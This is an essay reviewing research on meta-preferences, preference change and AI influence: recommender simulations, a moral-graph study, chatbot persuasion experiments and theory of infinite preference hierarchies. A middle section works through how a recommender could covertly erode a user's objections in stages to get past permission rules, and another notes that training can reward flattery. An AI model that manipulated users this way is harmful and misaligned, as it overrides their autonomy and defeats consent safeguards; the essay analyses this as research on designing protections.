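Suppose a listener's taste is measured as an angle, with folk at 0 degrees and jazz at 90. Her taste is at 0 degrees, and she wants it to be at 90. If the recommender offers only what matches her present taste, her taste will stay where it is. If it always aims halfway between her present taste and the taste she wants, it will start with music at 45 degrees. Suppose that she always takes what it offers, and that each choice moves her taste a tenth of the way towards the item. The first choice then moves her taste by 4.5 degrees, and every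 choice closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap, so she will be more than halfway to jazz after 14 choices.

In the thesis, the mechanism moved preferences in the direction the simulated users wanted. It also made recommendations less accurate, and made both recommendations and preferences much more homogeneous. We would expect some loss of accuracy, since a system that aims at what people wish they liked will be worse at matching what they like now.

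With a rule like the one in the example, the simulated listener is almost certain to come to like jazz, because the rule makes people like what they choose. A real listener might find that she can't stand the jazz she asked for, lose interest in changing, or never bother to correct the system. A simulation can't show whether real people's wishes are stable enough for such a recommender to use, or whether they would be happy with the result.

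Simulations are better suited to finding population-wide effects that no single user would notice. One such effect is homogenisation, which could well occur outside the simulation because real people's wishes also cluster. In the study by Baranski and colleagues, four goals accounted for 79 per cent of what students said they were trying to change. If recommenders helped everyone become calmer, more diligent, more sociable and warmer, the population would become more uniform than anyone had asked for, even though each user might approve of their own change.

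### Judging a change of values as a gain in wisdom

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people to judge moves from one value to another. They define a value as a set of things people pay attention to when choosing, where paying attention to them is part of living well and not just a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend expresses a value by looking for a place that allows intimacy, but not by checking that it is open.

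Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked participants what the answer should take into account. If they replied with a slogan or a rule, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It then summarised the participant's value on a card, which it managed to do for 97 per cent of participants. Merging cards that expressed the same value left 85 distinct values.

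GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another in a particular context. Participants each read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues use "wiser" to mean that someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that context. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with other things that matter. When a majority of participants agreed that a move was a gain in wisdom, the researchers recorded it as a link in what they call a moral graph, which had 100 links in its final form.

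They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed for web pages, which gives a value more credit when the values that link to it rank highly. Suppose three values each link to value A, and A links to value D. A has three direct links and D has one, so A would win on a simple count. PageRank also counts the credit that each link passes on, usually set at a share of 0.85. Each of the three starting values scores 1 unit, A scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55, or about 4.02. D ranks above A because people judged D an improvement on A, which they also judged an improvement on the three starting values.

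This can reveal expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more participants' judgments came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. The whole graph contained only one small cycle, so participants' judgments seldom went in a circle as Nadia's tastes in music do.

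Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants where their own value had ended up, next to one value that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. Eighty-nine per cent thought their value's position was fair. An appendix describes this figure as the share who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own, but the question doesn't support that claim, because participants could think the position was fair and still prefer their own value.

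Of all these studies, this one comes closest to measuring preferences about change itself, because people judged a move from one value to another and not just the result. But they judged it in a fictional person, and someone might admire a character's growth without wanting the same for themselves. A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. Giving some participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite move would help test this. If a majority called that a gain too, the link would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

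In later work, *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue for simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. They present the moral graph as a "thick" model of value, one with enough structure to distinguish a value from an addiction, a fad or a slogan. A personal assistant could use such a model to help users develop their values without drifting towards whatever is easiest to measure. For example, it might learn that a user who asks about health cares about vitality and joy in exercise rather than optimising lab results. AI representatives could also use moral graphs to negotiate on behalf of a population when decisions come too fast for polling. These are mostly proposals, and Edelman and colleagues say thick models are still largely theoretical, with few implementations.

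They also criticise attempts to repair preference models by adding meta-preferences. They argue that deciding which preferences are distorted and need correcting requires judgments from outside the preferences themselves. The moral graph also relies on an outside judgment, its definition of wisdom, but that definition is explicit, so people can dispute it.

### What behaviour alone leaves undetermined

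In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) show why a system can't infer what people want from their behaviour alone. What people do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the combined result. Observing behaviour therefore can't replace interviews or surveys.

Suppose Owen picks the football clip every time his feed offers one. He may love football and be good at choosing what he wants. He may hate it but be so bad at choosing that he always picks the wrong clip. Or he may have no preference and click out of habit. All three explanations predict the same clicks, so we can't tell which is right by collecting more clicks.

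Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we can't work out what someone wants by choosing the simplest explanation of his behaviour. An explanation such as "whatever he does is exactly what he wants" is always about as simple as the simplest one that fits the behaviour. A realistic account, with particular wants and biases, is likely to be more complicated, so a preference for simplicity would tend to favour the wrong explanation.

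Meta-preferences add another possibility, that Owen loves football but wishes he didn't. To choose between the explanations, we need assumptions that observation can't provide, such as that regret is a sign of a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People make them about one another all the time, usually with good results, so the theorem doesn't make Owen's wishes unknowable. But someone has to give the system assumptions about what counts as evidence of a wish, and even taking Owen at his word is such an assumption.

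### Answers that the question helps to create

Asking people has a different drawback. Kanwal and Tran's review indicates that eliciting a preference partly creates it, and an interview that Klingefjord and colleagues published in full shows how this might happen. The participant begins by saying that abortion is murder. Later the chatbot lists some things the participant has mentioned and asks whether they open up new possibilities, and the participant answers in the same words that they will. When the chatbot asks whether consulting the Bible brings more confidence and closer alignment with the participant's values, the participant says yes to both, again in the chatbot's terms. The resulting card may well describe something this person cares about, but part of its language comes from the chatbot.

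Participants told Klingefjord and colleagues that they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. They might have discovered values they already held or formed them during the interview. In a check on the merged cards, 95 per cent said that their assigned card represented them well, even though it had often come from another participant's interview. Many people may share the same values, but people may also readily accept a well-written and flattering description of themselves. Researchers could test this by having the same person talk to two chatbots with different instructions and seeing whether both conversations lead to the same card.

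Edelman and colleagues describe a similar problem in long conversations, where it becomes hard to tell preferences that users would have reported themselves from the model's suggestions that they merely accepted. The choice of questions matters too, because there are infinitely many possible comparisons and choosing a few already requires some theory of what people value. These problems can arise even when nobody means to change the user's meta-preferences, and a system that gained from particular answers would have a reason to cause them on purpose.

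A wish that someone forms during an interview may still have value. A teenager may first realise that she wants to be braver when an aunt asks about it, and may want it for the rest of her life. Whether the wish lasts seems more important than whether it existed before the question, and researchers can study whether it lasts by asking again later.

### Moral judgments that shift between sessions

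In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people the same questions repeatedly. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results come from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

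For each repeated choice, Keswani and colleagues counted how often people departed from their own most common answer. On average, people did this between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the two patients were hard to compare. If each answer departs independently with that probability, two answers from the same person will differ between 11 and 32 per cent of the time. A study that compared people's views before and after they used an AI system could therefore appear to show considerable influence when there was none.

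Some of the movement looked like more than random error. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. One group of 147 people gave steady answers but relied on fewer features over time, while another group of 153 changed both their answers and how much weight they gave different features.

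It is hard to tell why people's choices change. People who come to rely on fewer features may have worked out what matters to them, in which case an AI should follow their later choices. Or they may be tired and taking shortcuts, in which case it should follow their earlier ones. The choices look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation of learning from choices, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. That would help, but the questions could again shape people's answers. Taking longer to decide is not a reliable sign of a settled view either, since people who took longer over the recurring choices were, if anything, a little less consistent.

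The instability also made people harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher in the group that changed most than in the steadiest group. But the participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and they were judging patients, not their own preferences, so the study doesn't test Ashton and Franklin's belief that people's wishes about themselves are steadier.

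### How many orders people hold

The evidence about people's own wishes stops at the second order. Psychologists asked students whether they wanted to be more diligent, but not the third-order question of whether they were glad to want it. Stanovich's smoker John is only an illustration, and Armstrong's cut-off at the fourth order was a simplification. The moral graph arguably reaches a higher order, though its participants were judging fictional characters. If holding a value already means approving of a way of choosing, then judging a move between two values is a higher-order judgment.

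Preferences about the means of change have received even less attention. In 2022, Franklin and colleagues called for coordinated research on preference change, but none of these studies measured whether people would accept argument, reminders or hidden conditioning as a way of getting the traits they wanted.

A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could ask people who want to exercise more whether they approve of wanting it, then whether they approve of that approval, and repeat the questions a month later. Many people could probably give a stable answer to the first question, and some to the second. If asked about further levels of approval, they might just repeat their previous answer or make up a new one each time. Almost anyone would answer a question about a fourth-order preference, but the answer alone wouldn't show that they already had that preference before hearing the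 question.

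## What happens when the AI can also change the meta-preferences

A rule that consults people's meta-preferences protects those people only while their meta-preferences stay the same. Ashton and Franklin think such a rule would make manipulation harder. But they admit that a recommender could get around it by changing the meta-preferences first, and that nobody knows how easy this would be.

Suppose Bob's system has to ask before it shows him conspiracy content, and he refuses. For the next week it shows him none, but it recommends essays arguing that free people read whatever they like, along with jokes about people who worry what their feed is doing to them. When it asks again, Bob agrees, so the system never shows him conspiracy content without his permission.

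### A route in two stages

We can extend Bob's case, again with numbers invented for illustration, to see when this would benefit the system. With a penalty of 1,000 for changing Bob against his wishes, direct influence produces a net gain only if the number of steps, H, is at least 13.

Now give the system another action, which removes Bob's objection in one step at a cost of k. The cost covers whatever Bob dislikes about that step. The system then shows him the content for the remaining H−1 steps. He scores the first exposure at −100, with no penalty on top, and each later one at 100. The total is

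−k − 100 + 100(H−2) = 100(H−3) − k.

If k is 50, the route is worth −50 over three steps and 50 over four. Its value is therefore positive from H = 4, nine steps earlier than for direct influence. At any longer horizon it beats direct influence by 850 points, because the system gives up one exposure worth 100 and loses another 50 points to avoid a penalty of 1,000.

Discounting no longer protects Bob either. A discount rate of 10 per cent a step was enough to rule out direct influence, but the two-stage route is still advantageous from H = 4 and has a value of about 670 over a long horizon.

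All of this depends on k being small, and it might not be. If Bob saw that losing his objection would lead to his becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would mind losing it about as much as becoming one. At k = 1,000, the two-stage route is worthwhile only from H = 14, one step later than direct influence, so the system has no reason to use it. The route's advantage therefore comes from Bob minding the harmless-looking first step less than the change it makes possible. Such gaps are common. For example, many people who would refuse to join a cult would accept a dinner invitation from a friendly stranger.

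### More orders of protection

Suppose Bob also has a third-order preference for keeping his objection. The system then has to remove that preference before it can remove the objection cheaply. If he has protective preferences up to order n, the system can work from the top down, since nothing protects the highest one. This takes n−1 steps, and the whole route is worth

100(H−n−1) − (k₂ + k₃ + … + kₙ),

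where k₂ is the cost of moving the second-order preference, k₃ the cost of moving the third-order one, and so on.

If changing each order of preferences carries a penalty of 50, the route becomes worthwhile once the horizon H reaches 7 with n = 4 orders, 16 with n = 10, and 151 with n = 100. Each added order raises this minimum horizon by 1.5 steps on average. As long as the penalty for each order is finite, no fixed number of orders can keep the route from being worthwhile at every horizon.

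In this example the delay stops being useful even sooner. Assume the penalty of 1,000 already covers everything Bob dislikes about being changed outright. Once he has eight or more orders, the system loses less by taking the penalty than by dismantling them all, so it can still gain from H = 13.

A system that discounts the future is easier to stop. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a step, protective preferences up to the eleventh order make the staged route unprofitable at every horizon, because the remaining exposures are worth too little by the time the system has removed those preferences. But eleven orders is far more than anyone has found in a real person, and Bob would probably have two or three.

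### Objections the system may not outweigh

A stricter design would forbid the system to do anything Bob currently objects to, however much it stood to gain. This stops the system from showing him the content while he objects, however far ahead it plans, but it could still remove his objection first and then show him the content. The rule checks whether Bob objects just before the system shows him the content, and by then he doesn't. Treating his third-order preference as a constraint too only means that the system has to start at a higher level. At the highest level, there is some preference that Bob has no opinion about losing, and the system can start there.

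To rule out the staged route, the constraint would have to cover changes to the objections themselves, or hold the system to the objections Bob had at the start. Both versions work over any horizon, but both would also block changes that many people would think good. A person with anorexia may want not to want food, and a therapist has to work on that wish as well as on the eating. A man brought up to believe that novels corrupt people may object to being moved by one, and later be glad that a friend talked him out of the objection. The friend's influence fits the formula for the staged route as well as the influence of Bob's feed does.

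Kanwal and Tran's cap on total influence is less sweeping. It counts how far the person has moved, with or without permission. Because the designers set the cap, the system can't loosen it by persuading the user. Even if Bob comes to welcome the content, the shift in his outlook still counts toward the cap. This protection disappears if users set their own caps, as one would want for people who are eager to change, because the system could then start by persuading Bob that his cap was too low.

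The route also becomes less attractive if the effort it takes grows with the horizon. In the example, Bob's objection matters only at the moment he changes, so the system has to remove it for only one step, and it makes no difference if the objection returns the next morning. Suppose instead that the system needs his permission for every exposure, and his objection returns unless the system keeps working to remove it. If k is 50 and this work subtracts 40 from the system's gain on each exposure, the route is worthwhile from H = 6. If it subtracts 100 or more, the route is never worthwhile, because nothing is left of the gain.

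To tell which of these cases is realistic, as well as doing the arithmetic, we need to know how hard it is to change people's views about being changed and how long such a change lasts.

### Whether higher-order preferences are steadier

Ashton and Franklin believe that meta-preferences are steadier than other preferences, and they cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* in support. They use the philosopher L. A. Paul's term "transformative experiences" for events that change meta-preferences too, such as chronic illness. Having a first child is another standard example. A woman may be determined never to become someone who talks only about nap times, but a year after the birth she may have lost that determination and not regret losing it. Such cases are hard for a rule based on permission because the person can't know beforehand what the change will be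 like, so her earlier refusal or consent is partly a guess.

Illness and parenthood can change people's meta-preferences, but this doesn't show that a conversation can, since few conversations alter a person's life as much as a diagnosis does. A companion app that someone talks to every night for two years might be an intermediate case.

Kanwal and Tran review research that suggests a similar mix of stability and change. They place higher-order preferences in the layer they call identity, along with long-term plans and commitments, and cite evidence that such commitments shape behaviour across situations and over time. They also argue that preferences in every layer change as people age and as one generation replaces another.

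Ashton and Franklin review a finding that gives a reason to expect the opposite of what they claim. People often come to value an option more because they have chosen it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Many people have probably never considered whether they mind being influenced by an app, let alone whether they want to go on minding. If so, their meta-preferences would be easy to change. Clicking "yes" on a consent screen is also a choice, and a user who makes it might come to see themselves as open to being changed.

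A preference's long life also doesn't show that it can resist pressure. Someone may have disapproved of hidden persuasion for thirty years because nobody tried to talk them out of it. We can learn from ordinary life how often meta-preferences drift, but the cost k depends on what happens when a capable system tries to change them.

### What conversations with language models can shift

Several experiments from 2026 tested such pushes on moral views and values. Of these, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing people's standards of judgment. The researchers built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules that hold whatever the consequences, and the other from what would produce the most well-being overall. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma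 with one of the chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

Lyu and colleagues estimated separately how far people's judgments follow rules and how far they follow consequences. Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from and left the other unchanged. Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-following than the other group, which scored 0.98 higher on consequences. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

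Participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so they may partly have remembered their earlier verdicts. Memory is less likely to explain everything, though, because in a second experiment the shifts carried over to people's evaluations of social and political policies.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults rate on a nine-point scale how wrong various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For four of the acts, participants then talked with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and for four others they talked with a chatbot that kept to other subjects. When the persuasive chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and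 then to 6.8. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed.

The design has a weakness because the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on a second attempt anyway. The comparison acts began near the middle, at around 5.4, so they had little room to show the same drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversations. Participants' views on punishing the wrongdoers changed less consistently, so a shift in one judgment need not spread to related judgments.

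Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, it matters for anyone who objects to covert influence, because Bob can't refuse a step he doesn't notice.

The chatbots in both experiments were instructed to argue for something. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested chatbots that were instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or promote any value. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. For one of the three dilemmas, participants either talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or read a fixed AI-generated text.

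After each dilemma, participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. Those who had talked to a model gave more weight than the readers did to personal interests, especially achievement and power, and less to tradition, security and other people. The shift was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. It had almost disappeared after the next task, which participants did without an AI. The session usually took about half an hour, so the effect faded within minutes.

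Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values active during a particular judgment, which shift easily, from a person's overall ranking of values, which usually changes slowly over years. Their result fits this distinction. But they also cite a 30-minute exercise, designed by psychologists and run without a language model, whose effects on values were still detectable four weeks later. It is therefore unclear why some shifts last and others don't. Lyu's chatbots argued for a position across 20 dilemmas, and participants were tested on those same dilemmas. Rahman's models covered one dilemma without arguing for a position, and participants were tested on their general values. Any of these differences could explain the results.

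Both lasting and brief shifts could be dangerous for Bob. If his meta-preferences behaved like the moral inclinations in Lyu's experiment, about 60 to 75 per cent of the change would remain after two weeks, and a system that needed his continuing permission could maintain the change with occasional conversations. If they behaved like the values in Rahman's experiment, the change would last only minutes, but that would be long enough for him to press a button granting permanent permission.

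### Standards for friends and partners

Researchers have also studied what people expect from one another after weeks of talking to an AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with one of three chatbots every other day for three weeks, or to a group that used no chatbot. One chatbot affirmed whatever the user thought, one stayed impartial and one challenged the user.

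Users of the affirming chatbot came closer to preferring AI over friends and family for advice than users of the impartial one did, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). Both effects are small (about 0.2 standard deviations), and people did not spend less time with others. The loss of satisfaction was linked to how close the chatbot came to making people feel as well understood as their friends did. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI can lead people to expect more from human relationships.

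*Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) reports interviews with Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the app Soul. One participant said she had come to imagine a more ideal partner and felt she might rather not date at all if she couldn't find someone like the AI. Some participants also worried about how these new standards would affect them in the long run. That worry is a meta-preference, or close to one, and it had survived the change in their standards. This is a small piece of evidence that people can acquire a preference from an AI and still be able to disapprove of it.

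*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day experiment that measured a first-order preference, whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with an AI than with a human. The share who preferred the AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent. It rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned to have personal conversations and fell by 1.2 among those assigned to impersonal topics, so the passage of time doesn't explain the increase. The figures don't show whether the people whose preference changed were pleased about it.

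### Beliefs, values and permission

Teng and colleagues contrast their experiment with earlier work in which personalised conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Those conversations changed factual beliefs, and someone who stops believing that the moon landings were faked may care about the same things as before.

The line is hard to draw in practice. A participant who becomes more lenient towards the manager may have changed her mind about favouritism, or she may have started to imagine the relative supporting three children. Lyu's method is less exposed to this problem because it looks for a pattern across 20 dilemmas, though the chatbots could still have raised new factual considerations in each.

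The difference matters for the safeguards because Kanwal and Tran's epistemic integrity constraint covers only factual errors. Without telling Bob anything false, a system could persuade him that a free adult shouldn't be afraid of ideas. This would remove his objection, and the constraint wouldn't prevent it.

None of these studies measured meta-preferences directly, before and after an AI tried to change them. Lyu's participants changed how they judged dilemmas, but nobody asked them, before or after the conversation, whether they wanted their moral standards to change. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) is a starting point. When people described the AI they wanted, 18 per cent opposed systems that actively push a position and try to influence users, some because they wanted to make their own decisions and others because they worried about bias. The other 82 per cent didn't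 necessarily approve, since many may not have raised the subject. The survey also can't show how many of the 18 per cent would still object after a week of friendly argument with an AI.

Researchers could test how easily an AI can change meta-preferences by asking several hundred people which kinds of influence they would allow an assistant to have on them, then assigning each person to one of three chatbots. One would argue for being open to change, another would argue for caution, and the third would talk about gardening. The researchers would repeat the questions that day, the next day and a month later, then offer everyone a real change, such as a feed designed to alter their taste in news. The gardening group is essential because people's answers to identical moral questions vary between sessions even without persuasion. The results would give a rough idea of how much persuasion it takes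 to shift a second-order preference and to maintain the change. Separate questions about whether people wanted to keep their objections to being influenced would provide a similar estimate for third-order preferences.

### Changes that nobody intended

Lyu's and Teng's chatbots changed people because researchers had instructed the chatbots to. The models in Rahman's experiment made people more self-interested, and the affirming chatbot in Ibrahim's made people's friends seem less satisfying, though nobody had asked for either effect. A system could also weaken a meta-preference by accident.

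Carroll and colleagues compare two definitions of an incentive to influence people. Under the stricter one, from Everitt and colleagues, a system has an incentive to control someone's preferences if it could achieve a different score by setting them itself. Bob's system has such an incentive, since it avoids a penalty by removing his objection. Carroll and colleagues' own definition is broader because it also covers side effects that gain the system nothing.

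Some researchers focus on changes the AI has an incentive to cause, because they expect accidental changes to do less harm. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, citing a simulated recommender in the work of Farquhar and colleagues where the assumption seems to fail. The distinction may make little difference to the person affected. If a flattering chatbot leaves someone unable to see why they ever objected to flattery, they have lost the same protection whether or not the change raised the chatbot's score.

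Training on approval can produce both kinds of change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare a model's responses and the model is rewarded for the ones they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the objective that counts only a person's final preferences, because raters judge a response after reading it. Such training can reward a model for flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

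The raters are usually not the people who later use the model, and they tend to judge short exchanges, so training gives the model little direct reward for changing one user's meta-preferences over several months. But it does reward a manner that people approve of, and that manner may weaken their objections anyway. Users may not resist it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the affirming one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

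Training can also come to reward an accidental effect without anyone planning it. Suppose a company starts training its chatbot on how satisfied the same users are after six months. If users who have stopped minding flattery give higher ratings, the training will favour whatever made them stop minding. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences in this way.

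They propose that designers use a model of users, learned from records of past interactions, to predict the shifts a recommender would cause before releasing it, and restrict it to shifts considered safe. In simulations this avoided manipulation while still generating engagement. But records of what people watched contain little about whether they minded being changed by it. A model trained on them might correctly predict that Bob will watch more conspiracy videos by June but be unable to represent that he used to object to this change. To detect that he had stopped objecting, the company would have to ask him about it in January and keep his answer.

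## Whether the levels ever end or settle

An extra order of preference protected Bob only until his system removed it. If he had endlessly many orders, there would always be another for the system to remove. But it isn't obvious that an endless series of preferences makes sense, or that someone who kept consulting higher orders would ever reach a stable view of what to want. These are separate questions, because a series can be coherent and still never settle.

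### Why preferences outgrow any list of them

Maya's three dishes can be ordered in six ways, those six orderings can be ranked in 720 ways, and the number of ways to rank those 720 rankings has 1,747 digits. Each level is far larger than the one below it, but each is definite, so an endless series of levels is no more contradictory than the endless series of whole numbers.

No list can include every possible type of person if each type's description includes which types that person approves of. A list of three types allows eight patterns of approval, so at least five belong to nobody on the list. A longer list doesn't help, even an infinite one. Suppose a woman approves of exactly those types on the list who don't approve of themselves. If she were on the list, she would approve of her own type if and only if she didn't, which is a contradiction. So she can't be on it, and adding her makes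 a longer list that is missing another type. This is a version of Georg Cantor's proof that every set has more subsets than members.

Most of the missing patterns matter little, because nobody could hold them. Cantor's argument counts every arbitrary list of approvals, but people approve of kindness or courage for reasons, and those reasons connect their judgments. It may therefore be possible to exclude enough patterns to stop the growth while keeping the preferences people actually have.

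### A space that contains its own preferences

Epstein and Wang (1996), in *“Beliefs about Beliefs” without Probabilities*, found a way to do this for a large class of preferences. The problem comes from game theory. When Ines plays cards with Tom, her best move depends on the cards and on what Tom will do. His move depends on his preferences, which depend partly on what he expects hers to be, and so on without end. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir had solved this problem in 1985 for players whose beliefs are probabilities. Epstein and Wang wanted a solution that also covered people who dislike bets with unknown odds, since probabilities don't describe such people well.

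They represent a person by how she ranks "acts", which are like bets. An act specifies a payoff for every way things might turn out. At the lowest level, the payoffs depend only on the cards. At the next level, they can also depend on how Tom ranks the acts of the lowest level, and each further level adds another layer of this kind. Every ranking has to meet a few conditions:

- For each act, there is exactly one guaranteed payoff that the person considers equally good.
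- An act that pays at least as much as another however things turn out is at least as good.
- The ranking is "regular", which means, roughly, that the person's view of a complicated act follows from her views of simpler acts that approximate it.

Regular preferences don't have to be continuous, so a person's view of an act can still jump when a payoff changes slightly. Rankings at different levels must also agree, so if Ines prefers one bet on the cards to another at the lowest level, she can't reverse that preference at the next.

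Epstein and Wang proved that there is then a space of types, T, for which

T ≅ P(Ω × T).

Here Ω is the set of basic facts, such as the possible deals of the cards, and P(Ω × T) is the set of regular preferences over acts whose payoffs depend on both the facts and people's types. The symbol ≅ means that the two sides match one to one, so every type has its own ranking of these acts and every permitted ranking belongs to a type. One level for each whole number is enough to build the space, and a further level would add nothing.

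Ganguli and Heifetz (2012) proved in *Universal interactive preferences* that such a space exists under much more general conditions. Roughly, it is enough that a countable collection of data (a list that may be endless) can encode each preference.

Epstein and Wang also describe a version with only one person, who is unsure how she feels, how she feels about those feelings, and so on. The theorem covers rankings of bets about types, whereas a meta-preference ranks being one type of person against being another. Suppose Owen can buy a bet that pays £100 if he turns out to love football more than he admits. If he would pay £80 for it, he probably suspects that he does, but his price doesn't show whether he is glad about it. The theorem does show that preferences can refer without contradiction to a space that includes themselves, so self-reference alone is no reason to reject an endless series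 of meta-preferences.

### Deciding how to decide

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, studied a related regress that comes from the effort of making decisions. Suppose someone can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. She has all the information that determines the better choice, but she can't see which it is. She could use a computer to find out, but she may not know which method to use or how long it would take. She could buy a book about methods, but it might be a waste of money. Each way of deciding is another option she can be unsure about.

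Lipman looks for a set of options that includes every way to reduce the person's uncertainty about the options in that same set. Such a set would be a fixed point, because looking for further ways to decide would add nothing to it. But if every way of sorting the possibilities counted as a calculation, there would always be more calculations than possibilities, and here too no set could include them all. So Lipman limits how many layers of uncertainty a single calculation can draw on.

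Even with this limit, one layer for each whole number is usually not enough. Someone could plan to do a calculation about the bottom layer, then one about the next, and keep going up for as long as necessary. This plan uses all the layers, so it doesn't belong to any particular one. Lipman therefore continues the series past the whole numbers, with a position called ω that comes after all of them, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on. Lipman proves that if the series goes on long enough, it reaches a position where it stops growing, but the proof doesn't show how to construct the final set of options.

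Meta-preferences can extend beyond all the finite levels. A woman might want to be free of vanity at every finite level. Her wish is about all of those levels at once, so it can't belong to any one of them. She could then ask whether that wish is itself a little vain, and the levels could continue from there.

The series is a tool for the person building the model, and it doesn't require anyone to think through infinitely many layers. The woman choosing between the two payments considers the options she can see, including thinking for longer, and picks the one that seems best. An ordinary endless series is enough under stricter assumptions, for example if each calculation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many layers, and nobody can calculate for more than a fixed number of steps. Those assumptions seem reasonable for human beings. Either way, some doubt remains, because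 no procedure in the model can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

Lipman's solution works less well for Owen. The woman's one goal is to get more money, and her levels differ only in what she knows about how to get it, whereas Owen's levels differ in what he wants. Lipman completes the model by assuming that people choose whatever seems best to them, but one thing seems best to Owen as a football fan and another as his own critic.

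### How many levels fit in a mind

Perhaps people's preferences stop after a few orders. A finite brain can't hold infinitely many separate judgments, and the evidence about people's wishes for themselves goes no higher than the second order. On this view, Owen has no seventh-order preference, and an AI should look only for the two or three levels that a person really has.

The finite size of the brain doesn't quite prove this, because a single habit of mind can produce answers at every level, just as knowing how to add lets people add numbers they have never thought about. Someone who is thoroughly pleased with herself can truthfully report that she approves of her approval of her approval. But a new level matters only if it can change the verdict, and these extra answers don't. Owen's suspicion of snobbery changed it at the third order, but it is hard to think of a realistic case where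 the sixth order would.

A model of a limited mind doesn't need a sharp top level. In *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Kets (2012) models players in games who can have a finite depth of reasoning because their picture of other players' higher-order beliefs is coarse. In a similar model of preferences, Owen could clearly distinguish loving football, wishing he didn't and suspecting that wish, but could not tell the higher levels apart.

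The number of levels isn't fixed, though. If a friend asks Owen whether his suspicion of snobbery is just snobbery in reverse, he may form a fourth-order preference on the spot. An AI that talks to him can add a level by asking him such a question. And an AI that copied only his present levels would copy mistakes he would correct if he noticed them. So even if people have preferences at only a few levels at any one time, we need to know where their preferences end up if they keep revising them.

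### One mind at every level, or a series of corrections

Alignment researchers have discussed two ways to take account of all the levels without computing each one. One is to treat every level as a question for the same mind. Alice says what she wants to eat, then whether she approves of wanting it, then whether she approves of approving. Because Alice gives all the answers, we can look for a self-endorsing state, in which she judges that she should stay exactly as she is, instead of following the levels up forever.

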